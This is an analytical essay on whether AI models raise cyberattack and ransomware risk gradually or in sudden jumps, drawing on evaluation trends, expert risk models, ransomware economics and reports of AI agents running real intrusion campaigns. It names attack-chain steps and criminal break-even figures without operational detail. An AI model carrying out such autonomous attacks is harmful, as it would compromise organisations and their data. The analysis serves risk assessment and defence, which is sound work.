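Each pairing of group and firm goes from certain failure to certain success in a single step, but no more than a third of all attacks start to succeed at any one step. The curve would be even smoother with more kinds of group and firm. The last column supports this view less well, because if the best-defended firms also have the most to lose, damage barely changes at first and then rises fivefold between levels 2 and 3.

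Real attackers differ in ways that should spread their thresholds out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts them partly by how long they pursue a goal, with separate tiers for less than a day and for one to seven days. A patient attacker can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts, so they may need less help from the model. Across their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

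Attackers also get capable models at different times. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best freely downloadable model it had tested, performed about as well as a four-month-old leading closed model on short cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on the longer ranges. Criminals who depend on free models would therefore reach a given threshold some months after those with access to the best ones. But AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months, and as the gap narrows, staggered access does less to spread out the rise in risk.

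Targets also differ, and one comparison directly tests the effect of averaging across them. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared the same two OpenAI models that produced the sharp break on AISI's range. In its FrontierCyber test suite, models look for unknown flaws in a variety of real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". On another suite, which tests whole attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

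Success roughly doubled on most of these measures, which is a large gain for one generation but smaller than the jump from zero to 100 percent on AISI's single range. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human judgements of difficulty are evidently only a rough guide to where a model's thresholds lie.

Averaging smooths the curve only if thresholds are spread out relative to the size of each improvement. If thousands of firms run the same product, a model that can exploit a flaw in it crosses all their thresholds at once. A single release may also advance several levels. In the example, a jump from level 1 to level 4 would raise the share of attacks that succeed from 11 to 89 percent, skipping the intermediate rows of the table. Even when total risk rises smoothly, a particular firm's risk can jump when a model crosses that firm's threshold.

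### The length of cyber tasks that models complete

The size of the step from one release to the next depends partly on how capability is measured. Evaluators use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, so they cover only part of a real attack.

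Other researchers have made similar estimates. Peters (2025) applied the method to five cyber benchmarks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he calls a rough research note. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the growth rates Lyptus estimated, and Clark (2026) quotes Lyptus's horizon for the best models in *Import AI 452*.

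| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | About 5 months | 6 minutes, at 50% reliability |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | – |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months, since late 2024 | – |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 | 3.2 hours, at 50% reliability |

The horizons in the last column do not form a single series. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, or one every two months over the roughly nine months between the two studies. Neither study found growth nearly that fast in its own data, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and test conditions. The doubling times are more comparable, and they suggest exponential growth that was speeding up, which is compatible with the gradual view. When AISI left out single models to test its 4.7-month figure,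 the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, substantially exceeded AISI's trends. In July, AISI counted them among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

The best evidence for a smooth trend stops at about the point where the trend may have broken, because AISI's test has too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model solves every task, the test can give only a lower bound on its time horizon. AISI had limited how much text a model could process per task, partly to keep success rates low enough to measure. When it lifted the limit, it could no longer calculate a horizon.

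Software engineering is a useful comparison because it draws on related skills. AISI calculates that horizons on the software tasks of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. So a model that stood out on cyber tasks changed the software trend only slightly. METR updated its own work in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Much of hacking is the kind of task that suits models better, because it is usually easy to check whether a break-in worked. METR has the same trouble with measurement as AISI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities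 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

AISI's tests of a later version of Mythos Preview also favour the gradual view. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, which no model had completed before. Developers keep improving a model between releases, so what looks like one leap to outsiders may be several smaller steps inside the company.

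### Why completed attacks still matter

The reply to the scoring argument is that pass-or-fail is often the right way to score an attack. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit can be given partial credit, but a ransomware group earns nothing for getting most of the way to the victim's data. At 2,000 attempts a year, the figure in the ransomware baseline, the 20-step example would produce about 23 completed attacks at 80 percent reliability per step and about 717 at 95 percent. Victims would be right to see this as a jump, even if the underlying skill had grown smoothly.

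A steady trend can also produce a rapid change on the calendar. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task is then:

P(success) = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 50% time horizon)

A model succeeds 0.4 percent of the time at a task eight times as long as its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. After three doublings, the horizon equals the length of the task, and success reaches 50 percent. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, that takes 14 months, with no break in the trend. Success on hacking puzzles has risen about as fast. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them.

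Proponents of the gradual view reasonably respond that the formula is too strict for real attacks. Some incomplete attacks still do harm, and an attacker who fails at a step can often try again or ask a person for help. If the model in the 20-step example gets one more try at each failed step, completion rises from 44 to 95 percent over the same range of reliability, so completed attacks roughly double instead of multiplying by 30. This holds only if the defender doesn't notice the first failure and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which won't be true if the model lacks the skill for that step.

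Both sides can agree that skill mostly grows smoothly and that completed attacks may still rise very fast. They disagree about whether people tracking partial progress would see the rise coming. On The Last Ones they could have, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway before any model finished. The threshold view remains strong where partial progress can't be seen, for example when a model achieves nothing at a step until it can find a previously unknown flaw, or when many targets share the same weakness and are compromised together.

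## The view that attackers' and defenders' circumstances set the limits

Supporters of the threshold and gradual views disagree about how fast harm rises with skill, but both groups assume that a lack of skill is attackers' main limit. Sceptics of that assumption point out that a criminal group also needs partners, a safe place to operate and victims willing to pay. A much better model supplies none of these, so on this view it matters less whether new skill arrives suddenly or slowly.

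### Joining, hiding and getting paid

In SaferAI's workshop on ransomware, some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting into a gang, and that AI helps little with that. LockBit, once the most active ransomware gang, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a gang by reusing old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Murray and colleagues report the counterargument that victims are more likely to pay a group whose name they recognise as a credible threat and whose website people visit to look for leaked data.

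These barriers keep out newcomers but don't stop established groups from changing what they do. The ransomware baseline includes only ten of about 200 groups, those that attack small firms in one particular way. If AI made that kind of attack more attractive, the count could rise several times over because existing groups switched to it, even if no new criminals entered.

A second limit is the risk of being caught. The experts agreed that AI could save groups a great deal of time on technical work, but some doubted that groups would attack more often, because every attempt may attract attention. If each attempt had a 0.2 percent chance of leading the police to the group, the police would find 33 percent of groups that made 200 attempts in a year and 86 percent of groups that made 1,000. The argument is weaker for groups in countries that don't prosecute them.

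The experts were most doubtful about AI's effect on payment. Ransomware groups already demand what they think a victim can afford, and asking for more may put the victim out of business. Whether a victim pays depends largely on its policy, its backups and its insurer's advice. Some experts, though, expected AI to help attackers by finding more damaging data or writing more persuasively in the victim's language. A few also worried about nastier attacks, such as threats to harm hospital patients, which could raise the maximum ransom.

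The simulated experts' most likely values for the same scenario show how little they expected AI to change the victim's side of the transaction:

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average payment by those who pay | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
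| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The number of groups rises by about three-quarters, while the share of victims who pay ends where it started. These figures are rough, and the share who pay at saturation could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 62 percent.

Limiting ransom payments also does not cap the harm from attacks. Ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the baseline, and a firm that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. According to *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, recovery costs an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, which is 11 percent more than a year earlier. Refusing to pay reduces attackers' income, but this protects other firms only if attackers respond by attacking less.

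### When an attack is worth attempting

Whether they do depends on what an attack costs them. A group that cares only about money will attack a target if:

P(success) × average ransom per success > cost per attempt

In the baseline, the left side is 6.4 percent of $165,000, or about $10,600. The $165,000 already allows for victims who refuse to pay. The cost is much less certain. Murray and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that a ransomware operation spends at least $100,000 a month on salaries, servers and tools, though they doubt how well it fits a group of this kind. At 200 attempts a year, that would be $6,000 per attempt.

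On those figures, the business is only slightly profitable. The larger gang that supplies the ransomware takes about a fifth of each ransom, which leaves the group about $8,400 per attempt. If the share of victims who pay fell from 30 to 20 percent, the group would keep about $5,600 per attempt and lose money. More victims refusing to pay could therefore put a typical group out of business, provided its costs stayed the same.

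AI may well reduce those costs. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the average ransom that a successful attack must bring in for the attacker to break even. The costs in the table are illustrative. Including the gang's share, which the table omits, would raise every figure by a quarter.

| Cost per attempt | Average ransom needed per success | Payment needed if 30% of victims pay | Payment needed if 20% pay |
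|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $78,000 | $260,000 | $391,000 |
| $500 | $7,800 | $26,000 | $39,000 |

A fall in the payment rate from 30 to 20 percent raises the ransom an attacker needs to break even by half, but a tenfold fall in cost lowers it by 90 percent. If attacks become that cheap, victims' refusal to pay will do much less to limit them. A cost of $500 is plausible for the technical work alone, since the median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A criminal would also have to pay for infrastructure, negotiation and money laundering, which AI may not make much cheaper.

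Lowering the cost of each attempt could greatly increase the number of targets. If victims who pay give up about 2 percent of their yearly revenue, then at $5,000 per attempt only firms with revenue above $13 million are worth attacking. At $500, the cut-off is $1.3 million. If ten times as many firms are above the lower cut-off as above the higher one, the number of worthwhile targets grows tenfold.

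That growth is gradual if costs fall gradually and firms come in all sizes, but sudden if many targets are worth about the same. Suppose there are 10,000 dental practices, each yielding an average of $50,000 per successful attack, and 6.4 percent of attempts succeed. The break-even cost is then $3,200 per attempt, so none of the practices is worth attacking at $3,500 and all of them are at $3,000. A better model could have the same effect without cutting costs, because at $3,500 per attempt the practices become profitable to attack once the chance of success rises to just over 7 percent. A small and steady improvement in skill can therefore create a threshold effect through the economics of crime, which is usually used as an argument against thresholds.

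Whether an attack would break even matters less while skilled labour is scarce. A group that can manage only 200 attempts a year will use them on its best targets and ignore thousands of others that would also be profitable to attack. Attackers start pursuing the smaller targets when AI does enough of the work that attacking one firm no longer means passing up another.

Attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from a company that handles extortion cases, describes a shift towards stealing data without encrypting anything. Victims pay less often in such cases, and only 15 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). But a thief who takes only the data on the first machine can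 skip lateral movement and impact. Removing those two steps from the baseline raises the chance of success from 6.4 to 12.3 percent. If half as many victims pay the same average amount, expected revenue is about $10,100 per attempt, almost as much as before and for less work. This estimate is generous because the first machine may hold less valuable data, but it still suggests that criminals can sometimes avoid a bottleneck instead of waiting for a model that can overcome it.

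### How each side reacts to the other

Break-even also implies that the risk factors affect one another, because a higher chance of success attracts more attackers. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to SaferAI's approach, arguing that attacks may increase sharply once they become very profitable, and that returns may then diminish as victims spend more on defence and the easiest targets run out. Governments or companies might also intervene drastically if damage were visibly on course to become very high. Multiplying separate estimates could leave out these effects.

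The SaferAI team largely agreed. Its models treat the factors as independent and hold defences fixed, and the team thinks these assumptions are probably the models' biggest drawback. It could add statistical links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might leave the model no better. Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of the first version because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Roger would prefer to ask experts directly about total damage, though that raises separate questions about forecasting.

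A simple extension of the baseline shows how much these reactions could matter. Suppose the chance of success falls as attacks become more common, because defenders react and easy targets disappear:

P(success) = 6.4% ÷ (1 + attempts per year ÷ 2,000)

Suppose also that attackers keep joining until the average attempt only just covers its cost, with the average ransom fixed at $165,000.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
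|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,200 | 3.0% | 67 |
| $500 | 40,200 | 0.3% | 122 |

A tenfold fall in cost produces 18 times as many attempts but fewer than twice as many successes. If defenders did not react, the chance of success would stay at 6.4 percent, every attempt would remain profitable, and attackers would keep joining until they ran out of people or targets. The same fall in cost could therefore have a modest or an enormous effect, depending on how much defenders' reaction lowers the chance of success as attempts increase. The SaferAI models leave this relationship out, and nobody has measured it.

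Harm depends as much on when defenders react as on how strongly they react. If attackers made 40,200 attempts in a year before defenders had reacted at all, about 2,600 would succeed, more than 20 times the eventual level. Harm would jump and then fall back, so a long-run comparison would show only a gentle rise and leave out the worst year.

### More victims, but less money from each

Ransomware grew quickly in 2026. The security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on ransomware groups' websites in the third quarter, a record and 75 percent more than a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Check Point also counted a record number of victims that quarter, 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), and Comparitech counted a record 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets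 New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

Groups post these claims themselves and often remove victims who pay, so a falling payment rate inflates the counts, though probably not by much. If groups removed every victim who paid, a fall in the payment rate from 30 to 20 percent would raise the share of victims listed from 70 to 80 percent, increasing the counts by only 14 percent.

GuidePoint's figures also show roughly where the growth in victims came from. The number of active groups rose 47 percent, from 76 to 112, while the number of victims per group rose 19 percent. On the logarithmic scale SaferAI uses to divide credit between factors, the increase in groups accounts for about 69 percent of the growth. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that the ten largest groups' share of the activity Check Point observed fell below half. In Coveware's cases, "lone wolves"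 who belong to no gang were the largest category in the second quarter, at 17 percent, but their share fell to 6 percent in the third.

This counts against the claim that gangs and reputations keep newcomers out. But a new name does not necessarily mean new people, since affiliates move between gangs and gangs rebrand. The number of names was also rising before AI agents could carry out much of an attack. Murray and colleagues cite a count that rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, a 40 percent increase, while police were breaking up large gangs. The growth in 2026 may partly continue that trend.

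The figures on payment fit the sceptics' case better. The *Cyber Extortion Review* from Veeam, which owns Coveware, shows that the average yearly share of victims who paid fell from 77 to 24 percent over seven years. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80 percent of Coveware's cases ended without payment. GuidePoint's payment rate fell from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, but the later figure represents only about six paying clients out of 29.

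One reason is that victims have learned that paying does not guarantee their data will be deleted. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they found that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue and reportedly received a ransom to delete them, but a second criminal group had samples of the data. Coveware finds that victims are especially wary of the newest groups that specialise in stealing data. If so, newcomers that break their promises may damage the market they are joining by making later victims less likely to pay.

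Lower payment rates seem to have held total ransomware revenue down. Claimed attacks rose by about 50 percent in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) reports that total payments nevertheless fell by 8 percent, to about $820 million. These figures imply that revenue per claimed attack fell by almost 40 percent. Judged by ransoms alone, the threat would appear to have stopped growing.

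The gang Clop shows that a technically successful attack can fail to make money. It buys a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software, steals data from as many of its users as possible, and extorts each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, probably earning Clop tens of millions of dollars from a flaw that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. In its latest campaign, Clop had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, but GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments. The stolen files were mostly engineering documents, which put less legal pressure on victims than customers' personal data would. A more capable model might help Clop find another flaw, but it would not make those documents more valuable.

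Attacks kept increasing while the revenue from each one fell, so the payment figures are not evidence that criminals are giving up. Attackers' costs may also have fallen, as the break-even calculation would predict if AI were doing more of the work. Or many new groups may not yet have discovered how few victims pay, and will fail once they do. There is too little public data on attackers' costs to decide between these explanations.

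### Automated attacks and the race to patch

Estimates of how much attackers use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives a high estimate, but a link could mean anything from a better-written email to an agent that runs the whole attack. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) describes only seven incidents involving AI agents. In one, in July, agents mapped 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, compromised 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days.

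Counting incidents understates what one attacker can do. The security company GreyNoise traced a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, to an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents compromised at least 11 of those organisations in 26 seconds. A team of ten people making 200 attempts a year could not have come close to that pace. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the attacker didn't need one of the leading American models.

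The campaign also gives the sceptics some support. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) reports that the attacker quickly gained administrator rights over the whole network in at least 12 of the 395 organisations, or about 3 percent. The true share may be higher, and the attacker may not have tried everywhere. But the number of organisations an automated campaign enters is a poor measure of how many it seriously harms.

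The effort an attack required used to protect organisations too small or obscure to be worth a criminal's time. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, describes an agent that did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes and attacked indiscriminately. GuidePoint concludes more generally that "risk models that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor should be revisited". This applies directly to the ransomware baseline, whose figure of 200 attempts a year is based mainly on staffing.

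Defenders respond mainly by installing security updates, and they have less time to do it. PaperCut released emergency updates on August 27, and GreyNoise dates the attacker's activity to August 31. Hinton cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that, in the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation of internet-facing flaws with a public exploit took place within 48 hours of the exploit's release. Murray and colleagues' baseline relied on older British guidance, which warned that a tenth of devices may still lack an update four months after its release. If the slowest organisations still take that long, almost all of the attacks will come before those organisations install the update.

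It is less clear whether slow patching is already causing more ransomware. Beazley Security, an insurer's security company, reports in its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service rose from 14 to 28 percent in the third quarter. However, a survey by Sophos (2026) found that exploited flaws fell by 14 percentage points to 18 percent of cases, while malicious email and phishing together made up half. The two companies cover different victims and periods, and a single quarter is too short to establish a trend. If email remains the usual way in, a model's ability to exploit software will affect fewer attacks than tests of that ability suggest.

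Defenders use AI too, and developers have given some of them early access to new models. Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) explain in *When AI Agents Attack* that the aim was to let the organisations behind critical software find and fix flaws before similar models spread. In June Anthropic extended access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Csernatoni and Pawlak also note that the model struggled in AISI's test against a hardened network with active defenders. The models that later beat AISI's hardest range faced no security staff, so their success does not show how much active defenders would slow them down.

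Finding flaws faster helps only if someone installs the fixes. Beazley counted 36,962 newly published software flaws in the third quarter, more than the roughly 30,000 that Murray and colleagues cite for a whole year. A large company can automate much of the extra patching, but a firm with one part-time technician may fall further behind with each batch. GuidePoint expects more frequent losses at such small organisations, which were once not worth a human attacker's time.

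## What the arithmetic of an attack chain allows

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute over AI and cyber risk, although another part depends on data that nobody has. If an attack needs every step to succeed, using AI to improve one step can raise the attack's overall chance of success only up to a limit, which depends on how often attackers fail at that step today.

### The most that one step can add

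In the ransomware baseline, attackers who get as far as lateral movement succeed at it 65 percent of the time, counting all the moves an attack needs. An AI that never failed there would raise this to 100 percent and leave the other eight steps unchanged. The chance that a whole attack succeeds would rise in the same proportion, so every step has a ceiling:

largest possible gain from a step = 1 ÷ P(step)

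Lateral movement succeeds 65% of the time, so perfecting it would multiply the overall success rate by 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54. Out of 2,000 attempts a year, 197 would succeed instead of 128, and yearly harm would rise from $102 million to about $157 million. Further improvements in the model would add nothing at this step. Perfect performance at all nine steps would multiply success by about 15.6, because every attempt would then succeed.

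SaferAI's plausible range for the success rate of lateral movement is 50 to 80 percent. Improving this step alone could therefore at most double the number of successful attacks on firms of this kind if the rate is 50 percent, the case most favourable to the threshold view, and raise it by at most a quarter if the rate is 80 percent.

Improving one step can multiply successful attacks tenfold only if attackers now fail at that step at least nine times out of ten. The baseline has no such step, since even the hardest one, execution, already succeeds half the time. This is partly because SaferAI favoured attacks that were common in the past, and an attack becomes common only when criminals have a workable way past every step.

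Murray and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, in which amateurs attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and uplift is undefined because it is a ratio to the baseline. The researchers would have to estimate the new numbers from scratch, which they regard as a different problem. Their method is therefore least informative about the attacks for which a threshold effect would be most pronounced.

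The ceilings also apply only to probabilities, and the numbers of attackers and attempts have no natural maximum. If defenders did not react, a hundredfold rise in attempts, which automated campaigns make conceivable, would add more harm than perfect success at all nine steps. A neglected factor outside the chain therefore has more room to become decisive than any single step in it.

### Why an unchanged step can still matter more

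A ceiling limits the proportional gain from improving a step, but the number of extra victims also depends on how many attacks get past the other steps. The same reasoning applies to a machine that stops if any one part breaks. As Rausand explains in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, the effect of a small improvement in one part depends on how reliable the other parts are, not on the reliability of the part itself.

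Suppose AI raises the success rate of lateral movement from 65 to 90 percent. If the other eight steps stay at their baseline values, about 49 more attacks out of 2,000 succeed. If AI had already perfected those eight steps, 500 more would succeed. The number of successful attacks rises by 38 percent in both cases.

Supporters of the threshold view are therefore right that a step can become far more important to victims while AI's ability at that step stays the same. But the cause is progress at the other steps, which evaluators can measure as it happens.

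### Measuring the bottleneck

Because ceilings multiply, it is hard to tell from them alone how much of the attackers' difficulty lies at each step. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each step can be given a share of the total. The surprisal of a step is −ln P(step), where ln is the natural logarithm, and its surprisal share is that value divided by the total for the chain. SaferAI calls this share normalised surprisal. Since −ln P is the logarithm of 1 ÷ P, the surprisal share is also the step's share of the remaining possible improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

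| Step | Baseline chance of success | Ceiling | Extra successes in 2,000 attempts if the step were certain | Surprisal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 1.67 | 85 | 19% |
| Execution | 50% | 2.00 | 128 | 25% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 1.43 | 55 | 13% |
| Discovery | 85% | 1.18 | 23 | 6% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 1.54 | 69 | 16% |
| Collection | 90% | 1.11 | 14 | 4% |
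| Command and control | 90% | 1.11 | 14 | 4% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 1.18 | 23 | 6% |
| Impact | 80% | 1.25 | 32 | 8% |

Lateral movement is the third-largest obstacle in this chain. No step dominates, as one would expect of an attack that criminals carry out regularly.

The four easiest steps look negligible one by one, but together they have a ceiling of about 1.7, higher than that of lateral movement. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the same problem in nuclear safety in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It pointed out that a group of components can matter to safety even if none of its members does. SaferAI did not ask its experts about these four steps, so even if the human panel had thought that AI would perfect every step it assessed, its answers would have implied a 9.2-fold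 rise in success, not the full 15.6-fold rise.

A step's ceiling also measures how much defenders depend on their defences at that step. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two measures for the safety features of nuclear plants. The first, risk achievement worth, shows which features a plant most needs to keep in working order. In Rausand's form, it is the risk with a feature out of action divided by the present risk. This ratio, calculated for the defences at one step of an attack, is exactly that step's ceiling. The second, risk reduction worth, shows where better features would reduce risk most. It cannot rank the steps of a chain if defences are assumed to be perfect, because a perfect defence at any step stops every attack. A defender choosing where to invest has to consider what a realistic improvement at each step would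 cost.

### A firm with a well-divided network

The baseline firm has few internal barriers. Suppose an otherwise identical firm has segmented its network, dividing it into parts and restricting traffic between them, so that lateral movement succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Only about ten of 2,000 attempted attacks now succeed. The ceiling for lateral movement is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and lateral movement's share of the surprisal rises from 16 to 56 percent.

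An AI that made lateral movement certain would increase successful attacks on such firms from ten to 197, the same number as at the firms without barriers, because the barriers would no longer stop anyone. This one new ability would raise successful attacks by about half at firms without barriers and twentyfold at firms with them.

This is the clearest case in which a minor step could become decisive. Even an AI that only restored the baseline rate of 65 percent would raise successes thirteenfold. This assumes that better AI can get past the barriers at all, which arithmetic cannot establish.

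### How to divide the credit between steps

A step's surprisal share measures how much difficulty remains at that step. SaferAI used Shapley values to find how much AI has already contributed at each step. A factor's Shapley value is the average change it causes when an analyst switches the factors one at a time from their baseline values to their values with AI, in every possible order.

The number of additional successful attacks attributed to each improvement depends on the order in which the analyst applies them. Suppose AI raises the success rate of execution from 50 to 75 percent and that of lateral movement from 65 to 90 percent, so that successful attacks rise from 128 to about 265. If execution changes first, lateral movement adds 74 successes. If lateral movement changes first, it adds only 49, because fewer attacks reach that stage. The average is about 61, or 45 percent of the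 total increase.

On a logarithmic scale, the order stops mattering. Write g for a factor's uplift, or gain. Then:

log(risk with AI) − log(baseline risk) = log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ

Switching factor 1 adds log g₁ whether or not the other factors have changed, so the average over all orders is also log g₁. SaferAI's attribution share is this average divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the factors' logarithms.

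In the example, the gains are 1.38 for lateral movement and 1.5 for execution. Their natural logarithms are 0.33 and 0.41, so lateral movement's share is again about 45 percent. The two methods differ more when the gains are larger.

The sum counts each change by its size, whether it is a rise or a fall, because the shares could become absurd if rises and falls cancelled out. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers but cut the chance of success by 45 percent, risk would rise by only 10 percent, and the share for the number of attackers would be 727 percent. When each change counts by its size, that share is 54 percent, and the share for the chance of success is −46 percent. The drawback is that shares don't measure the size of the total change, so a step could account for half of a tiny increase or half of an enormous one.

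Attribution shares would equal surprisal shares if AI perfected every step, because each gain would then equal its ceiling. Lateral movement would get 16 percent of the credit at the baseline firm and 56 percent at the segmented one. While AI's help remains imperfect, the two shares can differ widely. A step where attackers often fail and AI has so far helped little has a high surprisal share and a low attribution share. Such a step is the best candidate to go from a minor factor to a decisive one.

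### Recalculating SaferAI's shares

SaferAI's human panel attributed a small share of the gain from late-2025 AI to lateral movement, but a larger share of the gain at saturation. The simulated experts expected lateral movement to improve very little between those two levels, and the values that Murray and colleagues published for the other steps show how this affects its share of the gain. The table covers the five technical steps for which the team asked about AI's effect, but not whether victims pay.

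The shares are recalculated from the most likely values, whereas the team's own analysis used averages. The last column divides up the change from one AI level to the other, excluding the baseline.

| Step | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturation | Share of gain, late-2025 AI | Share of gain, saturation | Share of change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 20% | 33% | 53% |
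| Execution | 50% | 61.2% | 60.1% | 41% | 25% | −6% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 17% | 22% | 29% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| Impact | 80% | 82.5% | 84.1% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

Lateral movement's share falls from 16 to 12 percent, the opposite of the rise that SaferAI reported from its human panel. Its chance of success still improves slightly, but the chances for initial access and privilege escalation improve much more. Lateral movement accounts for only 5 percent of the change between late-2025 AI and saturation.

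The two groups also disagreed about where AI had helped most by late 2025. The human panel named privilege escalation, while the simulated experts' values suggest execution. The finding reverses when different experts answer the same questions, so it gives little support to a general claim about lateral movement.

The recalculation is also weak evidence. The team held exfiltration and discovery fixed, but in the published results the most likely value for exfiltration rises from 85 percent in the baseline to 91 percent with late-2025 AI, and the value for discovery falls from 85 to 81 percent. These shifts presumably come from fitting curves to the estimates and sampling from them. The apparent gain of 7 percent at exfiltration is nearly as large as the 8 percent gain at lateral movement, so some of the gain at lateral movement may have nothing to do with AI.

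Both sets of figures predate the first models to complete The Last Ones, so they do not describe current models. One of those models, GPT-5.5, completed it in three of AISI's ten attempts.

### How shares can mislead

A step's share can rise even if progress at that step doesn't accelerate. In the following example, each new generation of AI improves lateral movement by 5 percent of its previous value. Execution improves quickly at first and then reaches its ceiling. The other steps don't change.

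| AI generation | Execution | Lateral movement | Lateral movement's share of the gain since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 68% | 8% |
| Second | 100% | 72% | 12% |
| Third | 100% | 75% | 17% |

Lateral movement's share more than doubles between the first and third generations, although its own progress never speeds up. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that AI had crossed a threshold at this step. Analysts can easily prevent this mistake by publishing each step's own gain beside its share.

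Shares at two capability levels also cannot show whether the change between them was sudden. But the ceiling limits the size of any jump, whatever the shape of the curve. If lateral movement starts at 70 percent, improvement in that step alone can raise successful attacks by at most 43 percent.

The order of the bottlenecks can depend on how an analyst summarises uncertain estimates. Lateral movement is a greater obstacle than privilege escalation by the most likely baseline values (a surprisal of 0.43 against 0.36), but a slightly smaller obstacle by the averages (0.45 against 0.48). When two steps start this close together, a reversal like the one SaferAI reported is weak evidence of a threshold.

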